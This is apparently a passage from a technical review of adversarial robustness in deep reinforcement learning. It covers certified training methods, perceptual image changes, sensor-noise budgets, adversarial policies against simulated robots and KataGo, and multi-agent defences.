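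The budget again covers the whole episode, and the derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. Kumar, Levine and Feizi's result appears to justify this assumption when the budget limits the Euclidean length of the changes. The result should also cover a budget on the sum of their absolute sizes, since that sum is never smaller than the Euclidean length.

The definition of "close enough" loosens quickly as the budget grows. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. At that noise level, a budget of 0.05 on the summed changes allows a total variation distance of 0.38, and a budget of 0.2 allows 0.95, so the proof has to cover almost any behaviour. The experiments used budgets of up to 1.

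Li, Panda and Xiang also varied how strongly training penalised risk, independently of the β used in the certificate. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than risk-neutral ones, especially for large budgets. This was true even when the certificate was risk-neutral. But too much risk aversion lowered the bounds, because the policies became too cautious to earn much reward.

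## Changes to the input that fall outside the certified range

For an Atari agent, a budget of 1/255 allows each pixel to change by one grey level on the usual 0-255 scale. A brighter screen or a slightly tilted camera can change pixels much more, even when a person hardly notices. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested agents trained with RADIAL and SA-DDQN (the double Q-network version of SA-DQN) under such changes.

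### Tilted, brightened and blurred screens

Korkmaz compared these agents with ordinary double Q-networks on Atari games, averaging each result over ten runs. Each test changed only what the agent saw of the game. To change brightness and contrast, Korkmaz replaced each pixel value s with αs + β, where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. Other tests rotated the image, shifted it by a pixel or two, distorted its perspective, blurred it or added compression artefacts. None of these changes requires knowledge of the policy, and most could come from a badly mounted or cheap camera.

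The impact of a change is the share of the agent's possible loss that it causes:

I = (clean score − altered score) / (clean score − lowest possible score)

In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an agent that drops from 21 to 0 has an impact of 0.5.

To keep the changes visually small, Korkmaz measured them with LPIPS, a distance that approximates human judgement. LPIPS passes both images through an image-recognition network and compares the activations inside it. Korkmaz also measured the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the agent's preferred action. A small rotation did about as much damage to ordinary agents as this attack, at a smaller perceptual distance:

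| Game | Rotation | Impact | Perceptual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 1.4° | 0.997 / 0.982 | 0.052 / 0.066 |
| JamesBond | 1.6° | 0.635 / 0.451 | 0.028 / 0.262 |
| Pong | 3° | 0.990 / 0.995 | 0.102 / 0.613 |
| Riverraid | 1.8° | 0.942 / 0.928 | 0.042 / 0.271 |
| TimePilot | 5° | 0.581 / 0.567 | 0.102 / 0.134 |

*Ordinary agents: rotation / Carlini–Wagner attack*

Some of the changes were less subtle. On BankHeist and TimePilot, blurring had a larger perceptual distance than the attack. On Riverraid, the contrast setting was α = 2.4 and β = −275, which turns a pixel of 150 into 85 and makes everything darker than about 115 black. A viewer would surely notice that change, although Korkmaz calls the changes visually imperceptible.

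The robustly trained agents faced the same settings on two games:

| Change | BankHeist | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 / 0.959 / 0.971 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 0.996 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.960 / 1.0 / 0.984 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.992 / 1.0 / 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 / 0.985 / 0.983 | 0.805 / 0.901 / 1.0 |
| Rotation | 1.0 / 0.992 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 0.990 |
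| Shift | 1.0 / 1.0 / 0.989 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |

*Impact on SA-DDQN / RADIAL / ordinary agents*

Nearly every change ruined the performance of all three agents, so these settings are too severe to rank them. The ordinary agent did best in four of the twelve cases, but never by more than 0.04. The one large difference on BankHeist favours robust training, because blurring barely affected SA-DDQN but ruined the performance of the other two agents.

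Korkmaz bases the claim that ordinary agents are more robust on a second experiment, which varied the strength of the brightness, contrast, rotation and compression changes. Ordinary agents lost less performance over a wide range of strengths. With β between 3.1 and 20, the adversarially trained policy lost almost all of its performance, while the ordinary one lost a negligible amount.

That result is surprising because an ordinary Q-network loses every point in Pong when an attacker can change each pixel by one grey level. Evidently the network is vulnerable to particular patterns of pixel changes, but not to a uniform change in brightness. The robust agent's collapse is less surprising, because SA-DQN's protection in Pong ended between 3/255 and 5/255, about where the brightness changes in Korkmaz's test began to cause damage.

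*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the finding as evidence that certified adversarial training limits how well policies generalise. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) cites Korkmaz only for the weaker claim that adversarially trained policies may still be sensitive to such changes. The weaker claim has much better support because the table shows it directly for both methods.

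### How far outside the box these changes lie

None of this contradicts a certificate. Raising the brightness by 10 grey levels moves every pixel by 10/255, or about 0.039, ten times the budget of 1/255. That budget allows whole-number brightness changes of only one level up or down.

A shift by one pixel can take the input much further outside the certified range than the brightness change does. If a sharp vertical edge separates black from white, the shift changes a column of pixels from 0 to 255, which is 255 times the budget. Even an edge between two greys 100 levels apart produces a change of 100 times the budget. On a screen of 84 by 84 pixels, the black-and-white edge affects only one column, so the average pixel changes by about 3 levels, less than a third of the average under the brightness change. The shift is still larger in l-infinity distance, because that depends only on the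 pixel that changes most.

A larger budget would not solve the problem. At ε = 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the box around every possible screen contains the uniform mid-grey screen. A policy with a certified action at every screen would therefore have to choose the same action whatever was happening in the game.

### Why robust training might make matters worse

Korkmaz explains the result through spatial frequency, which is high for fine detail in an image and low for broad areas of light and dark. In a game screen, Korkmaz found that the Carlini–Wagner attack strengthened high frequencies, compression artefacts weakened them, and changes in brightness, contrast and perspective weakened low frequencies. On this account, agents trained only against high-frequency perturbations become more vulnerable to changes at other frequencies.

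The measurements show that the changes differ, but they were made on the images, not on the agents. Testing the explanation would require training agents on perturbations from one frequency band and measuring how much reward they lose under perturbations from the others. The box used in training also contains low-frequency changes, including a uniform change of one grey level. SA-DDQN's resistance to blur on BankHeist fits an agent that has learned to ignore fine detail, but RADIAL trained against the same kind of box and lost nearly all its reward there.

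Another possible explanation is the penalty itself. Suppose s₁ is the brightness of the ball and s₂ that of the background, which never changes during training. One policy responds to the difference s₁ − s₂ and another to s₁ alone, and both play equally well. With a budget of one grey level, an attacker can change the difference by 2 but s₁ by only 1, so a penalty on the largest change favours the second policy. If the whole screen then becomes 10 levels brighter, the difference stays the same but s₁ rises by 10. Robust training could therefore discourage a policy from comparing pixels, which would protect it from changes in lighting. This too is conjecture, and Korkmaz's experiments don't test it.

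### Bounding the brightness or the angle

The robust methods' guarantees cover only norm-bounded perturbations, but *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* suggests extending RADIAL to rotation and colour with a technique that Mohapatra, Chen and colleagues (2020) developed for image classifiers. Extra layers in front of the network compute the altered image from a few parameters, such as brightness, so that the output can be bounded over those parameters instead of over every pixel separately.

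In the small network worked through earlier, suppose a brightness change can raise or lower both inputs together by up to 0.2. At the observation (0.5, 0.2), the first hidden unit receives s₁ − s₂, which doesn't change, so h₁ stays at 0.3. The second receives s₁ + s₂, so h₂ lies between 0.3 and 1.1. The mean action 2h₁ − h₂ therefore lies between −0.5 and 0.3. This interval is exact here, and much narrower than the interval of −1.1 to 1.1 that IBP gave when the inputs could move separately by the same amount.

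Contrast is similarly easy because αs + β is linear in α and β for a given image. Rotation is harder because a pixel near a sharp edge changes abruptly with the angle. One can divide the range of angles into small intervals and bound the output over each. On an 84 by 84 screen, rotating by 1.4° moves a corner by about 1.5 pixels. Covering 1.4° either way may take a few hundred intervals if every pixel must stay within one grey level of its value at the middle of its interval. A certificate at 1/255 around the image at the middle of each interval would then cover the whole range.

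Korkmaz's BankHeist agents could not be certified against a 1.4° rotation without different training, because that rotation ruins their performance. Bounds over parameters such as the rotation angle are an established technique for classifiers, but the RADIAL paper only proposes them for policies.

Some visual changes should change the policy's action. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to produce realistic false frames, such as a street from which a pedestrian has been removed. A driving policy certified to act the same with or without the pedestrian would ignore pedestrians. In Korkmaz's tests, by contrast, the right action stays the same, since brightening a Pong screen does not move the ball.

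The false frames drove both SA-DQN and an ordinary Q-network to the lowest possible score in Pong. On Freeway, with every frame altered to fit the true history, SA-DQN scored 19.4 and the ordinary network 1.2. In a driving simulator, the ordinary network did better, scoring 9.8 to SA-DQN's 5.4. Robust training can help or hurt outside the certified range, and the certificate doesn't indicate which.

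### What ε = 0.075 means for a joint

Unlike pixel values, a robot's readings come in different units, so Zhang and colleagues apply ε to normalised readings. For SA-DDPG, they divide each reading by its standard deviation, σᵢ, in data from an ordinary policy, so the budget for coordinate i is εσᵢ in its original units.

Suppose that during normal walking, a knee's angle has a standard deviation of 0.2 radians and its angular velocity has a standard deviation of 2 radians per second. At ε = 0.075, the attacker may change the angle by 0.015 radians, or about 0.9°, and the velocity by 0.15 radians per second. The same ε would allow three times as much change for a joint that swings three times as widely. If each policy were normalised on its own data, a robot with a cautious gait would face a physically smaller attack than one with a vigorous gait at the same ε.

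The budgets vary widely between tasks. For SA-DDPG they ranged from 0.05 on Walker2d to 1.5 on Reacher, a simulated arm. A budget of 1.5 lets the attacker move a reading by up to one and a half standard deviations. If the reading follows a normal distribution and starts at its average, the allowed range covers 87 per cent of the values the robot ordinarily receives.

An engineer who knows the sensors can set a separate budget for each reading. If the angle sensor is accurate to 0.002 radians and the velocity estimate to 0.3 radians per second, the normalised budgets are 0.01 and 0.15. A single budget of 0.075 would be larger than necessary for the angle and too small for the velocity. The output bounds need only a minor change. In CROWN's formula, for instance, Σ εᵢ|λᵢ| replaces ε Σ|λᵢ|. Setting budgets this way works only for errors with a known limit.

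If the error exceeds the training budget, the policy may still perform well, but nothing guarantees it. Zhang and colleagues attacked their robots at several values of ε, and SA-PPO's lowest return was higher than ordinary PPO's at every value. But protection can also end abruptly, as it did when SA-DQN collapsed in Pong.

Training with too large a budget can also reduce reward under smaller perturbations. On HalfCheetah, where both robust methods trained with a budget of 0.15, ordinary PPO earned 5,518 under the MAD attack at 0.0375, compared with 4,630 for RADIAL and 4,169 for SA-PPO. By this measure, ordinary training would have been the better choice for a robot whose sensor errors never exceed 0.0375.

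### Sensor noise and physical robots

On Hopper, as on the walker, random noise within the budget did far less harm than an attack. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary policy lost 8 per cent of its return, SA-PPO with SGLD lost 13 per cent, and the convex version lost nothing. Returns varied so much between episodes that the 8 and 13 per cent losses are hard to tell apart, and neither is evidence that random noise requires robust training.

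Recent simulated tests use a wider range of errors. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) models sensor noise and time delays. A delay can put a fast-moving joint's reading well outside the box even when the sensor is accurate. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds Gaussian noise to every reading of the familiar simulated robots. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark for piano-playing robot hands, compares Gaussian noise, uniform noise and constant shifts at levels of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15.

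Whether a certificate covers a disturbance depends on the type of disturbance as well as its level. Uniform noise of up to 0.05 and a constant shift of 0.05 both stay within a box with ε = 0.05, but Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 takes each reading outside that box about a third of the time. For a policy with 17 independently noisy readings, like the walker's, all of them would stay inside at only about one step in 660. The certificate would then rarely apply, even if the noise did little harm.

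Tests on robots with cameras are more like Korkmaz's. *RobustVLA* (2025) shifts, rotates, recolours and partly covers the images in a simulated benchmark. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) changes the scene itself by adding a bulb that casts shadows, dimming the lights, or placing a red book and a toy tower in the robot's workspace. One of the image encoders it compares kept a larger share of its original success rate under some changes, but its original rate was much lower. Korkmaz's impact measure can mislead in the same way because it divides by each agent's own undisturbed performance.

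Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, tested a physical robot arm with artificial motion blur and with real dim lighting plus added noise. Their method adapts the observation to the disturbance, whereas SA-PPO and RADIAL limit how the policy responds to it. The arm succeeded in at most 10 per cent of attempts without the method and in 75 to 95 per cent with it. These success rates were measured under particular conditions, and there is no proven limit on the damage a different disturbance could do.

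Zhang and colleagues expected their penalty to help physical robots, because sensing errors are one reason policies trained in simulation fail in the real world. Their experiments, like those in the RADIAL paper, were all in simulation.

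## Opponents who act in the same environment

A wrestler can change what the other wrestler observes only by moving its own body, not by editing sensor readings, so the observations stay accurate. Only the rules of the game limit that movement, and they contain no budget ε.

In the SA-MDP, the attacker picks the observation ŝ inside π(a|ŝ), and the transition probabilities p(s′|s, a) stay as they were. If the attacker is a player with legal actions b, the policy's value under its worst opponent is

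V_opp(s) = min over b of Σₐ π(a|s) Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a, b) [ R(s, a, b, s′) + γV_opp(s′) ]

The policy now acts on the true state s, and p and R depend on the opponent's choice. If the policy is fixed, the opponent again faces an ordinary MDP, so reinforcement learning can train an adversarial policy, an opponent that learns to beat one particular victim using only legal actions.

A one-step certificate holds against any attacker who only perturbs readings within the budget, however well that attacker knows the policy. It doesn't protect against an opponent who moves. If the opponent shifts one foot by less than ε, the certificate proves that the policy will push exactly as before, but with the foot in its new place, that push may throw the policy's own robot off balance. If the opponent moves further, the certificate doesn't apply.

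### A perfect certificate that loses every round

In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that plays rock whatever it observes has an action deviation of 0, so its certificate holds for any ε. SA-PPO's penalty is 0, and RADIAL's adversarial loss equals the ordinary loss. But an opponent who notices that the policy always plays rock will play paper and win every round.

A policy that plays each move with probability 1/3, whatever it observes, also has an action deviation of 0. Its expected score is 0 against every opponent, so none can exploit it. Between these two extremes, a policy that plays rock with probability 0.4 and the other moves with probability 0.3 each loses an average of 0.1 per round to an opponent who always plays paper.

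The same problem affects policies that use their observations. Suppose a policy observes the opponent's last move as three numbers, 1 for the move played and 0 for the other two, and plays the move that beats it. Each action's score is the input for the move it beats. If each input can change by at most ε = 0.1, the preferred action scores at least 0.9 and the others at most 0.1, so every action the policy chooses is certified. After rock, this policy plays paper, so the opponent plays scissors. The policy then plays rock, and the opponent plays paper. An opponent who cycles through rock, scissors and paper in that order wins every round after the first, although every observation is accurate.

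### What a change in the transitions can cost

Suppose the rewards r(s, a) lie between 0 and R, and an opponent's behaviour changes the transition probabilities from p to p′. Let D be the largest total variation distance between p(·|s, a) and p′(·|s, a) for any state and action. The value of a fixed policy can then change by at most

γRD / (1 − γ)²

This is because every state's value lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ), so changing the transitions for a single step changes the expected value of the next state by at most D × R/(1 − γ). Discounting multiplies this by γ. If the change is repeated at every step, these amounts add up with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, which sum to 1/(1 − γ).

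With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 9,900 × D. No value exceeds 100, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.01. An opponent who blocks a doorway changes the next state with certainty, so D is 1.

The loss can be large even when D is small. For example, a robot may earn 1 per step while it stands, whatever it does, and face an opponent who knocks it down for good with probability 0.01 at each step. The robot's value falls from 100 to about 50, even if its policy ignores the observation and so has an action deviation of 0.

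Neither SA-PPO nor RADIAL-PPO limits D. SA-PPO's penalty doesn't involve p, and the advantages in RADIAL's loss reflect only the opponents the policy met in training. A policy trained by either method could still learn to play well, but only from its opponents.

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* that if the opponent's action distribution moves from its usual one by a total variation distance of at most d in every state, the victim's transitions also shift by at most d. For rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the victim's change in value by 2d/(1 − γ)². The argument above gives half that, d/(1 − γ)², when the reward also depends on the opponent's action. The shift in transitions contributes γd/(1 − γ)² and the direct effect on the reward adds d/(1 − γ).

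### Losing to an opponent on the ground

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which each robot practised against earlier versions of its opponent. In one game, a runner must get past a blocker to a finish line. In another, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper. In the third, sumo, a robot wins by staying upright after the other has fallen.

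The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained an adversary against it with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as long. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game. It could play against the victim without limit but had no access to the victim's weights. Training the adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

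In the running and kicking games, the best adversaries lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, and their victims lost control of their own bodies. The adversarial blocker won 86 per cent of its games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. An opponent that stayed limp or moved at random won less than 1 per cent, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to make the runner fall.

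To find out whether the victim was reacting to what it saw, Gleave and colleagues replaced the opponent's position in its observations with a fixed, typical starting position:

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47 | 78 |
| Adversarial | 86 | 1 |

*Percentage of games that the blocker wins*

Hiding the opponent from the runner made the runner much worse against a normal blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversarial one. The adversary therefore won by making the runner see something that disrupted its gait, even though the observation was accurate.

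SA-PPO's smoother policies might resist this kind of attack to some extent, since an adversary has less influence over a policy that reacts less to the opponent's joint angles. But an opponent lying down differs from a standing one by far more than the perturbation box allows, and the runner has to react to a standing blocker to do well.

In sumo, an adversary that falls over loses at once, so it can't lie down. One learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, and its victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Adversaries won 62 and 45 per cent of games against two other victims, fewer than the best normal opponents won. They were also much less successful when four-legged robots replaced the humanoids. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling fewer coordinates, 15 with the four-legged robot compared with 24 with the humanoid. However, the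 experiment changes the whole body, and a four-legged robot may simply be harder to topple.

When the runner retrained against its adversary, that adversary's win rate fell to about 10 per cent. A runner retrained only against the adversary lost its skill against a normal blocker. When the runner trained against both, the normal blocker won 57 per cent of games, up from 48 before retraining. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first adversary had originally, now by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Retraining had apparently removed the runner's weakness to strange observations but left a physical weakness, which robustness to false observations would not fix.

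### Beating a superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were not especially good players, so perhaps a stronger player would have fewer weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The observation is not in doubt in Go, because both players see the whole board. Each point is either empty or holds a stone, so if the input is 1 for a stone and 0 for none, an l-infinity box with ε below 1 around one position contains no other legal position.

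KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search, which looks ahead by trying out sequences of moves. Visits per move measure how much it searches, and with 4,096 visits it is far stronger than any human. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo. As it improved, it moved on to stronger versions, then to versions that searched more.

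The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, using 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. When they added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

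A second adversary, trained against the repaired program, lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. Until shortly before the capture, KataGo usually predicts with over 99 per cent confidence that it will win. This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7 per cent of games when it used 4,096 visits. Against the original program, it won 72 per cent of 50 games even when KataGo used ten million visits, a setting at which each move can take over an hour on an expensive home computer. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

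The adversary loses to human amateurs at Go, but it beats KataGo because KataGo evaluates one kind of position incorrectly. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack from game records and, without a computer's help, won over 90 per cent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from cyclic positions. After several months, the adversary won none of 50 games against the new version, even when that version used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5 per cent at 100,000. It still captured a ring, but in a slightly different way.

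### Three more attempts to repair Go programs

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on cyclic positions, which had by then continued for much longer. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and a new adversary then learned to beat KataGo. In each round, 18 per cent of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play, so it didn't forget how to play ordinary Go.

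The third defence used a different network design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points first, and its developer suspected that this made large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of the best human players when given enough search.

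All three lost to adversaries trained after the defence was complete:

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
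| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

*Visits are those of the defended program*

The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The attack works even though KataGo trained under that rule and its network receives an input that marks such moves as illegal.

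The nine-round program beat every earlier adversary in the contest, usually in more than 95 per cent of games. But an adversary from outside the contest, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the program, beat it in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. The program had learned to handle the rings it encountered in training, but a ring with another shape or a different group inside it could still defeat it. Human players find these variations equally easy to defend against.

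The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks. The separately trained adversary almost stopped winning at 4,096 visits, and further training didn't help. Defending against a fixed adversary took little computation. Within the nine-round contest, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of finding many different attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. They also suggest updating the program while it is in use, since all these adversaries trained against a frozen victim.

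*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the general pattern as a cat-and-mouse game, in which the attacker can respond to a defence against one known attack by designing a different attack. A valid certificate against false readings avoids this cycle, but nobody has a comparable proof covering every legal strategy in Go.

### Attacks by bystanders

An adversary can be a bystander rather than an opponent. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that take no part in the victim's task but share its surroundings, such as other cars on a road. These agents don't know the victim's reward, so they learn from visible signs of failure, such as damage to the victim or delays in its task. A recurrent network estimates how much each step contributed to the failure.

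Peng and colleagues tested this in the strategy game StarCraft II and in a driving simulator. In a StarCraft battle between two teams of eight soldiers, the victim team's win rate fell from 95 to 8 per cent. In the driving simulator, the success rate fell from 100 to 12 per cent on a highway and from 72 to 28 per cent at an intersection. In one StarCraft battle, retraining the victims raised their win rate under attack from 0 to 80 per cent, but cut their win rate without an attack from 95 to 35 per cent.

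Peng and colleagues also tried CAMP, a noise-based defence designed for attacks such as false observations. In a StarCraft duel, the defended victim won 6 per cent of games under attack, barely more than the undefended victim's 4 per cent. At the intersection, the defended car succeeded 44 per cent of the time under attack, compared with 28 per cent for the undefended car. Without an attack, the rates were 82 and 72 per cent. The defence may have helped somewhat at the intersection, but they conclude that it doesn't stop this kind of attack.

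None of these experiments on robots, Go, StarCraft or driving included an agent trained with SA-PPO or RADIAL-PPO. The CAMP results are the closest comparison, but CAMP is a different method and was tested on only two tasks. Neither those results nor the theory gives any reason to expect that an agent protected against false readings will also be protected against opponents.

### Training against more than one opponent

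Rock-paper-scissors also shows how self-play can fail. If each new policy learns the best reply to the latest one, rock leads to paper, paper to scissors, and scissors back to rock, so training never settles. Each policy in the cycle can be beaten. Fictitious play avoids this by replying to the average of all past policies. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average play approaches an equilibrium, at which neither player can gain by changing strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move with equal probability.

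Population methods, such as policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keep many policies and train new ones against a mixture of them. In rock-paper-scissors, if the population starts with only rock, the best reply is paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play paper, and the best reply to that is scissors. Once the population contains all three moves, the equilibrium plays each with equal probability. No reply gains anything against that mixture, so PSRO stops.

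This result assumes that the program finds an exact best reply each time and can continue until there are no new ones. In Go, finding the best reply is a hard learning problem, and the population might have to be enormous. Wang and colleagues consider population methods promising but note that they require a lot of computation. They also mention methods that approximate an equilibrium more directly, which have beaten professional poker players or learned Stratego, a game with a larger game tree than Go.

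Some retraining experiments have given more encouraging results than those with Go. *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues) develops a stronger attack that doesn't assume a zero-sum game, and reports that agents retrained against it became harder to exploit. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports that retraining against its adversaries also made victims substantially more resilient to adversaries trained with other algorithms. But the robot and Go results show that a retrained victim should also be tested against adversaries trained after its retraining, because resistance to existing attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones.

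In *PATROL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) aimed to provide a provable defence for two-player games. According to Peng and colleagues, PATROL treats training as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds. A defender who publishes a fixed policy is in the first player's position. The guarantee depends on the game being two-player and zero-sum, and Peng and colleagues add that the defender must know the attacking agent beforehand.

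Guo and colleagues report that PATROL was much more robust than earlier training methods and performed better without an attack. In the StarCraft duel, a victim trained with PATROL won 98 per cent of games without the bystander attack and 82 per cent with it. When the attackers retrained and their number changed, its win rate fell to 38 per cent. PATROL assumes a fixed number of players, so this result doesn't contradict its guarantee.

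### A guarantee of reaching the most robust policy

In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu and colleagues also offer a provable defence. They assume that at each step the attacker controls the other agent with a fixed probability, called the attack budget, and that the agent otherwise follows its usual policy. A budget of 1 gives the attacker full control. The victim's exploitability is the negative of its value under the worst attacker within this budget, so lower is better.

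The attacker first trains until it finds its best response to the current victim, then the victim takes one small step to improve, and the two steps repeat. A version that takes less computation updates both at the same time but gives the attacker a much larger learning rate, so that it stays close to its best response. If the attacker does not learn much faster than the victim, the two can keep cycling through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors.

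Liu and colleagues prove that the victim's average exploitability over training comes within any chosen error of the lowest possible. The required number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the inverse of the error. They prove this under several conditions:

- The game has finitely many states and actions, and each policy is a table that lists every action's probability in every state, so a neural network doesn't qualify.
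- Play under best replies must not concentrate on states that are very unlikely as starting states. A quantity called the mismatch coefficient measures this, and it must be finite.
- The defender knows the other agent's usual policy and trains for the right attack budget.

The most robust policy for one attack budget can fail at a larger one. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the other player plays scissors except when an attacker takes control, which happens with probability 0.3. The most robust policy is to always play rock. At worst the attacker plays paper, and the policy still earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per round. If the attacker has full control and plays paper, the same policy loses every round.

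The theorem also compares the trained policy only with the best available policy, which may itself do badly. For example, if the opponent can block the only door, even the most robust policy won't get through.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, and on simulated sumo robots. In the poker game, giving the attacker an exact best reply produced the least exploitable victim, and a large enough gap between the learning rates did almost as well. The sumo robots use neural networks and continuous states, so the theorem doesn't cover them. For these robots, they trained new attackers with PPO against each finished victim, as Gleave and colleagues had. The victim trained with two learning rates resisted these attackers better than those trained with one rate, by self-play or by fictitious play.

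### Teams whose readings are under attack

A problem with several agents can still fit the SA-MDP. If all the agents are on the same team and follow known policies, an attacker who changes only their observations still acts through the actions they choose. The proof that an attack can't harm a discrete-action policy during an episode if its actions are certified also applies to the team, provided that every agent's action is certified at every step.

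When an attack can change agents' actions, the risk grows with the size of the team. If an attacker can shift each agent's action distribution by a total variation distance of at most δ, and the agents draw their actions independently, the distribution of the team's joint action can shift by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ for n agents. With δ = 0.1 and four agents, this bound is about 0.34. One robot's wrong turn can also block another robot that chose correctly.

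*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) applied SA-PPO's penalty to a team of four robots that must reach their goals on an 8 by 8 grid within 64 steps. The robots share one policy, and each sees only the 5 by 5 cells around it. The attacker may change each input by up to ε but can't move a robot or an obstacle.

Ahmed's first method, Adv-PPO, adds SA-PPO's penalty to PPO and uses PGD to search for the worst observation, so it gives no proven bound. It also trains on some attacked observations, penalises changes in the action under random noise, and keeps the version of the policy that does best under attack. The training attacks target a frozen copy of the ordinary policy. When they instead targeted the policy being trained, that policy soon stopped exploring and chose almost the same action every time.

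The second method continues training with a loss called MACER, which rewards the policy for keeping its preferred action under Gaussian noise.

| Training | No attack | Average of 21 attacks | Worst of 21 attacks | PGD with five restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 72.5 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 79.2 |
| Adv-PPO with MACER | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 82.5 |

*Percentage of robots that reach their goals. The last column uses ε = 0.20*

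Robust training barely reduced performance without an attack and improved it in every attack column, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the attack. With ordinary PPO, only 2.5 per cent of robots arrived under a single FGSM step at ε = 0.20, while 72.5 per cent arrived under PGD at the same budget, with ten steps from each of five starting points. This is surprising, since PGD usually finds the more damaging perturbation. However, both attacks are designed to move the policy away from its preferred action, not to cause a traffic jam, so the attack that does this better may still do less harm to the team. Under PGD, the full method's gain is 10 points at ε = 0.20 and 33 at ε = 0.30, compared with 75 points in the worst-case column.

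Ahmed also certified the preferred actions by randomised smoothing, but the noise this requires lowers the robots' success rate to about 65 per cent when there is no attack. Ahmed therefore recommends using the policy without the noise and treats the certificate only as a measure of smoothness. With the version that had the largest certified radius, which was trained by imitating a finished Adv-PPO policy, only 57.5 per cent of robots reached their goals even with clean readings.

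The experiments used one small grid size and a single training run for the ordinary and Adv-PPO policies, so it is unclear how well the method would work with larger teams. The method also assumes that every robot on the grid is trying to cooperate. A hostile fifth robot could park in a narrow aisle and block the others, even if they all observed its position correctly.
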